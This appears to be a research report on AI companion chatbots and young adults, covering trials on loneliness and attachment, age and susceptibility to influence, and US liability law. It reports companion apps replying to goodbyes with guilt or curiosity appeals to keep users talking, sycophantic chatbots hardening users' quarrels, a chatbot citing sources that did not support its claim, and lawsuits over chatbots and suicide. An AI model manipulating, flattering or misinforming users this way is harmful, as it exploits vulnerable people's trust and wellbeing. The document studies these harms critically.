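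Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 students to one daily task for two weeks of their first semester, when many students have left old friends behind. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The team based Sam's supportive manner on research into good relationships (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Only the students who texted another person became less lonely (UBC News, 2026, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Their loneliness fell by about 9% (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*), while texting Sam was no better than writing in the journal.

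This does not contradict the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured, because a student can feel better after talking to Sam and still be as lonely two weeks later. But the human alternative in this trial was unusually easy to find, because the researchers provided a partner who had agreed to write every day. A student with nobody to text would have only Sam. Fisher writes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that people make better companions only "if we ask people to show up".

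Another student trial had a better result. Julie Cachia and colleagues gave 486 undergraduates at three US institutions either Flourish, an AI wellbeing app, or a place on a waiting list. After six weeks, those with the app reported less loneliness and a greater sense of belonging. The benefit may be exaggerated because students on a waiting list know they are missing out. Flourish is also a wellness product, not a simulated romantic partner. Still, the result suggests that what a chatbot encourages people to do may matter more than whether they talk to one.

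### Warmer models and attachment

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from Britain. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made one language model warmer or colder in controlled steps. They did this by adding a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding more of the vector made the model friendlier and more likely to talk about itself or claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

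In the main trial, a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or politics, with a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people talked to a model only once.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet attachment to the warm versions grew. Averaged over the month, their users were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end they were nearly 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, while very warm ones put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway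 to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern seen in addiction. About 23% of participants showed it. One more person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when warm models were combined with emotional conversations. These people felt sadder at the end of a conversation than they had before and enjoyed the conversations less, but they had not become addicted. Those changes are much less serious than neglecting friends or work. The cold models were deliberately aloof, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a provider made an ordinary chatbot a little less warm.

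The warm models neither improved nor harmed mental health over the month. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so a larger average effect is unlikely in four weeks, although a few people could still do much worse. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

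*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports another trial, a 21-day experiment with 183 people in which the control group played word games instead of chatting with a companion. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason to be careful with the word "addictive".

### Messages that delay a goodbye

Some companion apps reply to a user's goodbye with messages that discourage leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six apps and classified the replies. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it appealed to guilt, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye.

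| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37%. The apps made these appeals after only four exchanges on a new account or in a new chat. The audit doesn't show how they respond to someone who has used them for a year.

To test whether these replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. If the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Replies that expressed neediness or described grabbing the user's arm also kept people longer. Curiosity and anger explained much of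 the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

These appeals clearly affect what people do in the next minute or two, but De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether hearing them every night makes people dependent. In a separate experiment, needy or coercive replies made people more inclined to give up the app, but the promise of one more thing did not. That promise was also the most effective appeal, so using it carries little commercial risk. The most engaged users probably see these messages most often, since people say goodbye more in longer conversations.

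### From feature to dependence

Critics of companion apps often say that dependence develops in steps. The chatbot remembers the user, flatters her, is always available and objects when she leaves, so she returns more often and gradually sees less of other people. Experiments support some of these steps much better than others.

| Feature | What randomised trials found | What they have not tested |
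|---|---|---|
| Warm, relationship-seeking manner | More sadness at parting and more desire for AI companionship (Kirk and colleagues) | Whether this leads to lasting dependence |
| Memory | Mostly no effect over four weeks, though users saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (Kirk and colleagues) | Years of shared history |
| Flattery | More trust and more willingness to return (Cheng and colleagues) | Whether people do return more |
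| Constant availability | Less loneliness after two weeks without any AI assistant (Zhao and colleagues) | Limited hours compared with round-the-clock access |
| Emotional appeals to stay | Longer conversations after a goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues) | Repeated appeals over weeks |

The result for memory is surprising, because remembering someone seems central to being their companion. Participants noticed whether a model had memory, but even without it, they felt that the warm models were more personalised than the cold ones, so warmth may have partly made up for the lack of memory. Four weeks of short conversations also give a chatbot little to remember, compared with what a Replika user may have told it over three years.

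The main evidence on sycophancy comes from two experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If a student has quarrelled with her flatmate, a chatbot that takes her side may therefore make her more reluctant to face the flatmate and more drawn to the chatbot. A later study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) has a similar finding as its title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Zhao and colleagues list it among the studies that found little change in general wellbeing. Sycophancy is thus a plausible cause of dependence,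 but the experiments support only the early steps towards it, not dependence itself.

Studies of people who already use companion chatbots add detail but do not prove cause and effect. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that psychological impact was most strongly associated with how much users engaged with the companion, how much they saw it as acting on its own, and how much they felt they had a relationship with it. However, people who are already struggling may score higher on all three.

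### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and many users said their companion had become cold overnight. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) summarises earlier research in which some users experienced the change as equivalent to the companion's death. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

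General-purpose chatbots can cause similar distress. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, brought it back for paying users after protests, and retired it in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users campaigned under #keep4o and called the newer models "cold" and "robotic". The study compared several generations of GPT models and did not find that they had become less empathetic. Users may have missed a familiar way of talking, which another model cannot replace just by being equally empathetic.

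*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found the language of bereavement in discussions of the move to GPT-5. Users also worried about a companion's personality drifting while the version stayed the same, which came up in about 22% of the discussions about models. Unlike a death, such a loss has no clear end. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls this grief ambiguous because the companion may still be accessible after a change that the user experiences as its death.

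Like app reviews, online posts show that this grief exists, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. In the closest experiments, reactions were mild. In the British trial, sadness at parting rose in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and 44% chose to say goodbye to it although this took extra time. In the deactivation trial, two weeks without AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state. But most of those people had temporarily given up a work tool, which is different from losing a chatbot that someone regards as her boyfriend.

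Providers therefore face a difficult choice about whether to withdraw a risky model. Retiring GPT-4o, which was known to be sycophantic, may have protected some users while distressing others. By February 2026, OpenAI had good reason to expect that distress.

### Whether effects differ by age

None of these trials shows that chatbots affect people aged 18 to 25 more, or less, than older adults. In an exploratory analysis for the first version of their paper on the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found that older participants were more likely to end up emotionally dependent, but the effect was tiny and the researchers had not designed the trial to test it.

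Other findings on age concern who uses or likes chatbots, and a product can appeal more to one age group without doing that group more harm per hour of use. In the British sample, younger people were more likely to have sought companionship or emotional support from AI. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, making them roughly a third lower at 40 than at 20. *I am here for you* (2025) found that a chatbot with a relational style appeals to adolescents, especially socially and emotionally vulnerable ones. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) says that psychological effects vary substantially with age, attachment style and patterns of use, but it cites earlier work for this and does not test the effect of age.

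The timing of the measurements, rather than age, could explain why a chatbot did not make the UBC students less lonely, while the 40-year-olds felt better after talking to one. The students reported on two weeks, and the older adults reported on the minutes before and after a conversation.

Testing whether the effect differs by age would need a large sample. Suppose a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations in 40-year-olds and by 0.2 in 20-year-olds. A simple trial with equal numbers of each age, half of each group given a chatbot and half not, would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The French experiment had roughly that many participants, but it sampled all adults, so far fewer than half were aged 18 to 25. Measuring everyone's loneliness beforehand would considerably reduce the number of people needed.

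## Are people aged 18 to 25 easier to influence than older adults?

The chatbot trials provide little evidence about age, so the argument that young adults are easier to influence is based mainly on developmental psychology. Much of that research is about teenagers and their friends, and it covers several abilities that do not all mature at the same age.

Suppose a 19-year-old is thinking of leaving university. She needs reasoning ability to work out the consequences of leaving, and self-control under emotion to avoid withdrawing an hour after learning that she has failed an exam. If her friends are leaving and want her to join them, she also needs to resist social pressure. If someone persuades her that degrees are worthless, her openness to lasting attitude change affects whether she still thinks so a year later. She may weigh the consequences as well as a 40-year-old would and still be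 more likely to withdraw while upset.

### Reasoning ability

Basic reasoning ability changes little after about 16. *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Participants completed a working-memory task, named as many words as they could in a minute and repeated strings of digits backwards. In every country except Jordan, scores rose steeply until about 16 and then levelled off, though in four countries they rose slightly again towards 30.

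These tests measure mental capacity, not knowledge. A 19-year-old can keep as many digits in mind as a 30-year-old, but she probably has less experience with landlords, loans and doctors, so she may find it harder to tell when a chatbot's advice about them is wrong.

### Self-control under emotion

Self-control seems to develop for longer. Icenogle and colleagues also measured what they call psychosocial maturity. They tested whether people would wait for a larger reward, learn to avoid packs of cards that led to losses, and think before making the first move in a puzzle. Participants also reported how readily they gave in to friends. In the whole sample, maturity rose steadily from age 10 to 30. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* reports that an earlier American study of more than 900 people found much the same. Laurence Steinberg,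 who worked on both studies, told Inside Science that emotional maturity keeps developing "at least until age 22 or so".

Age explained only 9% of the variation in maturity between people, even though the sample included 10-year-olds, so many 18-year-olds must have scored higher than many 28-year-olds. The pattern also differed between countries. Maturity levelled off during the twenties in the United States, rose until the mid-twenties and then fell in Colombia, and had no significant relationship with age in Jordan or Kenya. If maturity followed a fixed biological timetable, we would expect the countries to look more alike, unless the tests worked differently in different cultures.

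Most of those tests took place in calm conditions. *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?* (Cohen, Breiner and colleagues, 2016) studied self-control under emotion more directly, in 110 people aged 13 to 25. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button when they saw one facial expression, such as calm, but not when they saw another. At times they knew they might hear an unpleasant noise (threat) or win up to $100 (excitement). At other times neither could happen.

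The 18- to 21-year-olds did worse than the 22- to 25-year-olds under threat. The table gives the gap in standard deviations. The third column converts the gap into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the older group would outperform one from the younger group, assuming scores in both groups follow a bell curve. If age made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

| Condition | Gap between the groups | Chance that the older person does better | Statistically significant? |
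|---|---|---|---|
| Calm faces, nothing expected | 0.38 | 61% | No |
| Calm faces, possible prize | 0.49 | 64% | No |
| Calm faces, possible noise | 0.66 | 68% | Yes |
| Fearful faces, nothing expected | 0.80 | 71% | Yes |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that young adults' self-control is still vulnerable to negative emotion. Their data fit that conclusion, but the younger group did somewhat worse in every condition. With only about 35 people in each group, the difference between the gaps of 0.49 and 0.66 could easily be due to chance, so the younger group may just have been a little worse at the task overall. Pressing a button at the sight of a face is also very different from deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice after a quarrel.

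Nobody in the experiment was older than 25, so it cannot show how a 20-year-old compares with a 40-year-old. *Differences in the Efficiency of Cognitive Control across Young Adulthood* notes that most studies treat everyone from 18 to 40 as a single group, which hides any change during the early twenties.

### Resistance to social pressure

The best-known experiment on peer influence found an effect that lasted beyond age 18. *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (Gardner and Steinberg, 2005) compared 306 people in three age groups, adolescents (13 to 16), youths (18 to 22) and adults (24 and older). Each person completed two questionnaires and a computer driving game, randomly assigned to do so either alone or with two others of their own age. Having company doubled risk-taking among the adolescents and raised it by 50% among the youths, but had no effect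 on the adults.

Later research has not consistently found this effect in young adults. Jason Chein and colleagues used another driving game, in which players who ran a yellow light saved time but risked a crash. Adolescents took more risks when their friends were watching, but two groups of adults did not, according to *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*. The younger adults were 19 to 22, almost the same age as Gardner and Steinberg's youths. The study had only about 40 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Nawa and colleagues also found, in a betting experiment published in 2008, that the mere presence of peers did not increase risk-taking among students aged 19 to 24.

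*Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (Steinberg and Monahan, 2007), the largest of these studies, suggests that resistance to friends' wishes is close to its adult level by 18. It pooled four samples with a total of 3,676 people aged 10 to 30. Participants chose between pairs of descriptions, such as people who go along with their friends to keep them happy and people who refuse even if it upsets their friends. On a scale from 1 to 4, average resistance rose from 2.91 at age 14 to 3.23 at 18, but only to 3.32 among those aged 23 and older. The differences between 18 and 30 were not statistically significant. Young people in one of the samples, who had all committed serious offences, answered the questions every six months for three years, and their scores also rose little after 20.

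More than half of the participants had been in trouble with the law, but the pattern was similar in all four samples. A bigger limitation is that the questionnaire relies on people's own accounts of their behavior. Someone may believe that she ignores her friends and still drive faster when they are in the car. Such a gap between belief and behavior could explain why Gardner and Steinberg found a peer effect in people aged 18 to 22, although friends can also make a game more exciting without pressuring the player.

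Studies of opinions, as opposed to behaviour, show that people gradually become harder to influence as they get older. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015) asked 563 people to rate how risky everyday situations were, showed them ratings that supposedly came from teenagers or adults, and asked them to rate the situations again. People of all ages moved towards the ratings they had seen, but older people moved less. *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* repeated the study with 590 new participants and found that influence declined from late childhood to late adolescence. The researchers who ran the repeat suggest that older participants may have been surer of their first ratings because they had met these situations more often.

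In one small experiment, adults followed advice to take high-risk gambles more than adolescents did. Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, gave 40 adolescents and 28 adults a gambling task with advice from fictitious peers. The adults were aged 20 to 38, so the result does not show whether young adults are easier to influence than older ones.

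### Lasting changes in attitude

The "impressionable years" hypothesis holds that people's political and social attitudes are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and become much more stable afterwards. One example comes from Bennington College in Vermont, where Theodore Newcomb studied students in the 1930s. Many came from conservative families and became more liberal at college. When researchers contacted them decades later, most still held liberal views.

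In 1989, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested whether young adults are easier to influence, using American election surveys that questioned the same people more than once. Attitudes changed most among adults aged roughly 18 to 25 and were much more stable in every older group. People over 65 also gave less consistent answers, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to random error in their responses. In 1998, however, Krosnick and Penny Visser found that people were more susceptible to attitude change in early and late adulthood than in middle age.

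These surveys support a difference between 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds better than most of the research on friends does. But they measure how much people's attitudes changed, which depends on how many new ideas people encountered as well as how easily they are influenced. A first-year student may meet a Marxist, a libertarian and a vegan in the same week, while her father has had the same colleagues for 15 years. Her views could change more than his even if any single argument would influence both of them equally.

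Chatbots can change adults' attitudes for at least a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK discussed political issues, for nine minutes on average, with chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. These figures combine adults of all ages, so they do not show whether the effect lasts longer in people aged 18 to 25 than in older adults.

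### The claim that the brain matures at 25

Many people explain young adults' behaviour by saying that the brain does not finish developing until 25. The claim seems to have grown out of a project that Jay Giedd began at the US National Institute of Mental Health in 1991. Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of 20-Somethings* describes how he invited volunteers back every two years for brain scans. Early results covered people only up to about 20, whose brains were still changing, so they could not show when development ended. The age of 25 appears to have started as a guess about what later scans would find.

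The guess has since been used to argue for legislation. In 2025, Colorado legislators considered raising the minimum age for buying stronger cannabis products from 21 to 26, and one advocacy group cited the age at which the brain supposedly finishes developing. The bill died in committee. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, a researcher there named Adinoff looked for evidence behind the claim and found no study that put the end of development at 25. A chatbot gave him that age with a list of citations, but none of them supported it.

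Brain scans show that development continues after 18. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* describes a study of brain networks in three groups, with average ages of about 11, 15 and 22. The networks were diffuse in the children and only beginning to look focused in the young adults. Those involved in social and emotional functions developed the most. The prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and self-control, also continues to change into the twenties.

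The age at which the brain counts as mature depends on what researchers measure. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, published in 2025, found major turning points, at around ages 9, 32, 66 and 83, in how the brain's connections are organised. *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers* found that a scan-based marker of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, was relatively stable only between about 37 and 69. A legislator who wanted to wait for the brain to stop changing could therefore defend an age limit of 25, 32 or 37.

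None of these ages marks the point when a person becomes hard to influence. The New York Times (2016) reported that some children have brain networks that look like an adult's but still behave like children. To learn whether 20-year-olds are easier to persuade than older adults, researchers have to test how both groups respond to persuasion.

### Vulnerability from circumstances

Young adults may also be easier to influence because of their circumstances. A student who has just moved to a new city may have nobody to ask whether a chatbot's advice sounds sensible, even if her own judgement is good.

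Arnett's idea of emerging adulthood is largely about young people's circumstances. He described it as a time when people in industrialised countries explore different kinds of work and relationships, move often, focus on themselves and still see many possible futures. When he asked Americans of this age whether they had reached adulthood, most said they had in some respects but not in others.

Critics doubt that the years from 18 to 25 are a distinct stage of development. John Bynner argued in 2005, using British studies that followed people from birth, that a long period of exploration was mainly available to those with more education and family support, while others moved quickly into work or parenthood. James Côté argued in 2014 that longer education and poor job prospects explain the delay in taking on adult roles better than psychology does. On their view, a 22-year-old with a job and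 a baby may have more in common with a 30-year-old parent than with a student her own age.

The age at which people leave home, for example, varies widely between countries. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, young people in Finland left their parents' home at about 21 on average in 2022, while those in Croatia left at about 33. If living away from family makes people more dependent on a chatbot, that risk would begin much earlier in Finland than in Croatia.

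Eileen Graham and colleagues combined nine long-running studies in 2024 and found that loneliness tends to fall between young adulthood and middle age, then rise again in old age. Lonely people may have fewer friends to contradict a chatbot, but this applies to older adults as well as young ones.

The onset of mental illness is more concentrated in young adulthood. A 2022 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by Marco Solmi and colleagues covered 192 studies and more than 700,000 people. The table shows when people with each type of disorder first became ill. Subtracting the first column from the second gives the share who became ill between 18 and 24.

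| Type of disorder | Began before 18 | Began before 25 | Began at 18–24 | Peak age of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mental disorder | 48% | 63% | 14% | 14.5 |
| Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders | 12% | 48% | 36% | 20.5 |
| Eating disorders | 48% | 82% | 34% | 15.5 |
| Substance use and addictive behaviours | 15% | 49% | 34% | 19.5 |
| Mood disorders | 12% | 35% | 23% | 20.5 |
| Anxiety disorders | 52% | 73% | 22% | 5.5 |

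(Some of the differences are a point off because of rounding.)

More than a third of psychotic disorders begin between 18 and 25, just after most legal protections for minors end. But neither age is a natural boundary for mental illness, since nearly half of all people who develop a mental disorder are already ill by 18, and about two-thirds of mood disorders begin at 25 or later.

Mental illness can make a person easier to influence in particular ways. Someone who is becoming psychotic may readily accept whatever fits his delusion but reject anything a chatbot says about seeing a doctor. His illness does not make other people his age easier to influence. Similarly, a 45-year-old who has recently divorced and moved to a new town may have fewer people to turn to than a 22-year-old who lives with his parents.

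### From friends to chatbots

Few experiments have compared how AI affects people of different ages. In one that did, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), the older adults were more easily persuaded. The experiment, conducted in Japan, compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each person considered two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In the first, pulling a switch would divert the trolley so that it killed one person instead. In the second, the only way to stop it was to push a man off a footbridge. Participants gave their answers, watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite view, and then answered again.

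| Dilemma | Aged 19–28 who reversed their judgement | Aged 65–83 who reversed their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The overall age difference in reversals was not quite statistically significant. If age made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. On a second measure, how far people moved along a six-point scale, the older group changed significantly more in the switch dilemma but not in the footbridge dilemma.

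The difference may come from experience with language models rather than age. About 84% of the younger group had used one before, compared with 12% of the older group, and people who have often seen ChatGPT make mistakes may be less impressed by its arguments. Tamura and colleagues found that prior use did not predict who changed their minds, but they had little data to separate its effect from that of age, because only nine younger participants had never used a language model and only nine older ones had. The two groups reported similar levels of trust in AI, and trust did not predict who changed their minds either.

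Doubt mattered more than trust in whether people reversed their judgement. They were more likely to do so if they had found the dilemma difficult or, in the switch dilemma, if they had felt less confident in their first answer. Young adults make many decisions for the first time, such as whether to sign a lease or leave a partner, so they may often have similar doubts. In the experiment, though, the older group was more confident and still changed its answers more.

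The experiment had no middle-aged group, so it cannot show whether 20-year-olds are easier to persuade than 40-year-olds. Its result would be compatible either with Visser and Krosnick's finding that people are most persuadable early and late in adulthood, or with susceptibility that rises steadily with age. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older people were also the more susceptible group, but the effect was tiny and concerned dependence rather than persuasion.

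Research on human persuasion may be a reasonable guide to how people respond to a chatbot's arguments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, though results varied widely between studies. Even if they are equally persuasive on average, a chatbot and a person may persuade different people. A 70-year-old might distrust a confident young canvasser but be impressed by a chatbot that seems to know everything.

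The experiments on friends are harder to apply to chatbots, because a friend can mock a cautious driver and tell others about it later, while a chatbot is not part of the user's social circle. But older adolescents have also shown the effect with simulated peers, so the peers need not be physically present. The effect disappeared when researchers added a slightly older adult to the group. A chatbot's influence may therefore depend on whether the user treats it as a friend of the same age, an older adviser or a reference book, and a provider can change this by rewriting the persona prompt. Knoll and colleagues found that most age groups gave more weight to adults' opinions than to teenagers', so a chatbot that resembles a friend would not necessarily have the most influence.

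Resistance to social pressure may also be the wrong ability to measure. Steinberg and Monahan asked whether people give in when their friends want something different, but a sycophantic chatbot usually agrees with what the user already wants. If the 19-year-old says she is thinking of leaving university, it may tell her that leaving would be brave and sensible. She then has no pressure to resist, so being able to stand up to friends would give little protection to her or to a 40-year-old.

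## Does negligence or product liability law protect an adult user?

Negligence and product liability law have no age limit. A 20-year-old harmed by a chatbot can bring the same kinds of claim as a 16-year-old, though some may be harder to prove. In the United States, these claims rest mainly on state law. California law matters most because many large providers are based there, and because a San Francisco court is handling twelve suits against OpenAI together, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

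The best-known ruling comes from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with one of its characters. The defendants replied that the chatbot's output was protected speech, that the app was not a product and that they owed Sewell no duty. In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed all but one of the claims to continue. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

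### Duty

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Courts normally assume that a company owed a duty if its own conduct created the risk. Since Rowland v. Christian (1968), they have made exceptions only for clear policy reasons, after weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how burdensome the duty would be.

The duty of care can apply to words. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off course, killing the driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, even though the teenagers were the ones driving.

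But people generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. A man on a pier who watches someone drown commits no civil wrong, even with a lifebelt beside him.

A chatbot case can fall under either rule. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she wants to end her life. If the chatbot agrees that her friends would be better off without her, she can argue that the provider made the danger worse. If it gives her a helpline number and the provider alerts nobody, she would be complaining that the provider did not rescue her.

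Conway treated Character.AI as a source of danger. In Florida, having physical custody of someone can create a duty to prevent their suicide, but Garcia accepted that the company never had custody of her son. She argued that it owed a duty because it controlled a product aimed at minors, but Conway found that she had cited no authority for this. Conway relied instead on a more general rule, reasoning that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. That reasoning does not depend on the user's age, so it would also cover a 20-year-old, but California courts do not have to follow it.

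If a provider only failed to help, the user has to show a special relationship, in which one party depends on another who has some control over the danger. Hospitals, for example, have such a relationship with their patients.

In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Legislators later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against an identifiable person.

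Tarasoff protects the people a patient might attack, so it fits a suit over a shooting better than a suit over a suicide. OpenAI is being sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Bellah v. Greenson (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend Tarasoff to require a therapist to warn a suicidal patient's parents. The therapist still owed the patient competent treatment.

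A chatbot provider usually doesn't undertake to treat its users, and nobody with clinical training reads most of the messages. It would also have to give far more warnings than a therapist, since OpenAI's figures imply that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. An app that offers characters labelled "therapist" has a weaker case for denying that it took on a therapist's role, especially if the characters claim to have a licence.

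The most difficult precedent for young adults who sue is Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988). Kenneth Nally, aged 24, was counselled by pastors who knew he had already attempted suicide. After he died, his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. A chatbot provider can argue that its product is, at most, another untrained listener. A plaintiff could reply that the provider, unlike the pastors, designed and sold a product that kept the user talking for profit.

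Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court (2018) is more favourable to users. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory after staff learned that he was hearing voices. The California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable steps to protect students from foreseeable violence during curricular activities. It reasoned that students depend on the university for a safe environment, that the university has more control over it than they do, and that the duty is limited to enrolled students. The court also noted that many students are living away from home for the first time and still learning to manage as adults.

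Some of this reasoning applies to chatbots. A provider controls what its software writes far more closely than a university controls its students, and it can identify its account holders. But users can open an account in a minute, and many have little connection with the provider beyond simple requests, such as asking for recipes. A court might therefore require signs of dependence, such as months of nightly conversations, before finding a special relationship.

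In Nguyen v. MIT (2018), the father of Han Nguyen, a 25-year-old doctoral student who died by suicide, sued the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a university must take reasonable measures to protect a student if it actually knows that the student has stated plans for suicide, or has attempted it while enrolled or shortly before. Reasonable measures might mean arranging clinical care or, if the student refuses it, calling an emergency contact. The father lost because Nguyen had not told university staff of any such plan, and his known attempts had come well before he enrolled.

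A user who types a plan into a chatbot has stated it plainly, but it is less clear whether the provider then "actually knows" of it. A human reviewer who has read the message does. If automated flags do not count as knowledge, a provider could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers, which would be perverse. If every flag counts, the provider may have to act on many false alarms. Massachusetts law does not bind California judges, but they could follow Nguyen as a workable middle course, since its duty begins at a stated plan and requires only reasonable measures.

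### Breach and defect

To show a breach of duty, the user can point to precautions that competitors already take. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult users name a trusted person whom the company may notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). A user of another chatbot could argue that her provider should have offered something similar.

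Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that a defective product caused the injury but need not prove carelessness. This rule usually applies to objects such as ladders and cars, and courts have long refused to apply it to ideas. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product.

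Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide. She had also complained that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those design choices.

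Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, see this as part of a wider change. Courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. A federal court in California took that approach to social media in 2023.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between design and content nonsensical, because nobody can explain the defect without discussing what the app does. His objection is stronger for an instruction that makes a character affectionate than for the lack of a reporting button. The instruction can do harm only through what the character writes, whereas the button is missing regardless of what any character says.

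California's state courts have been less willing to call online platforms products. In October 2023 the judge in charge of the state's social media cases ruled that platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*. A jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, so a user can win on negligence even if the court has ruled that the platform is not a product. The title that the San Francisco court gave its coordinated suits, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, though McWaters and Stubblefield treat it as a sign that courts are embracing product claims.

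The authority for the opposing view, that software is a service, is also weak. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, says courts have typically taken this view, but cites a 1984 tax case about programs on punch cards. Whether sales tax applies to a program is a very different question from who should pay for an injury.

If ChatGPT or Character.AI is a product, a claimant in California can prove that its design is defective under either of two tests, which the state's supreme court set out in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978).

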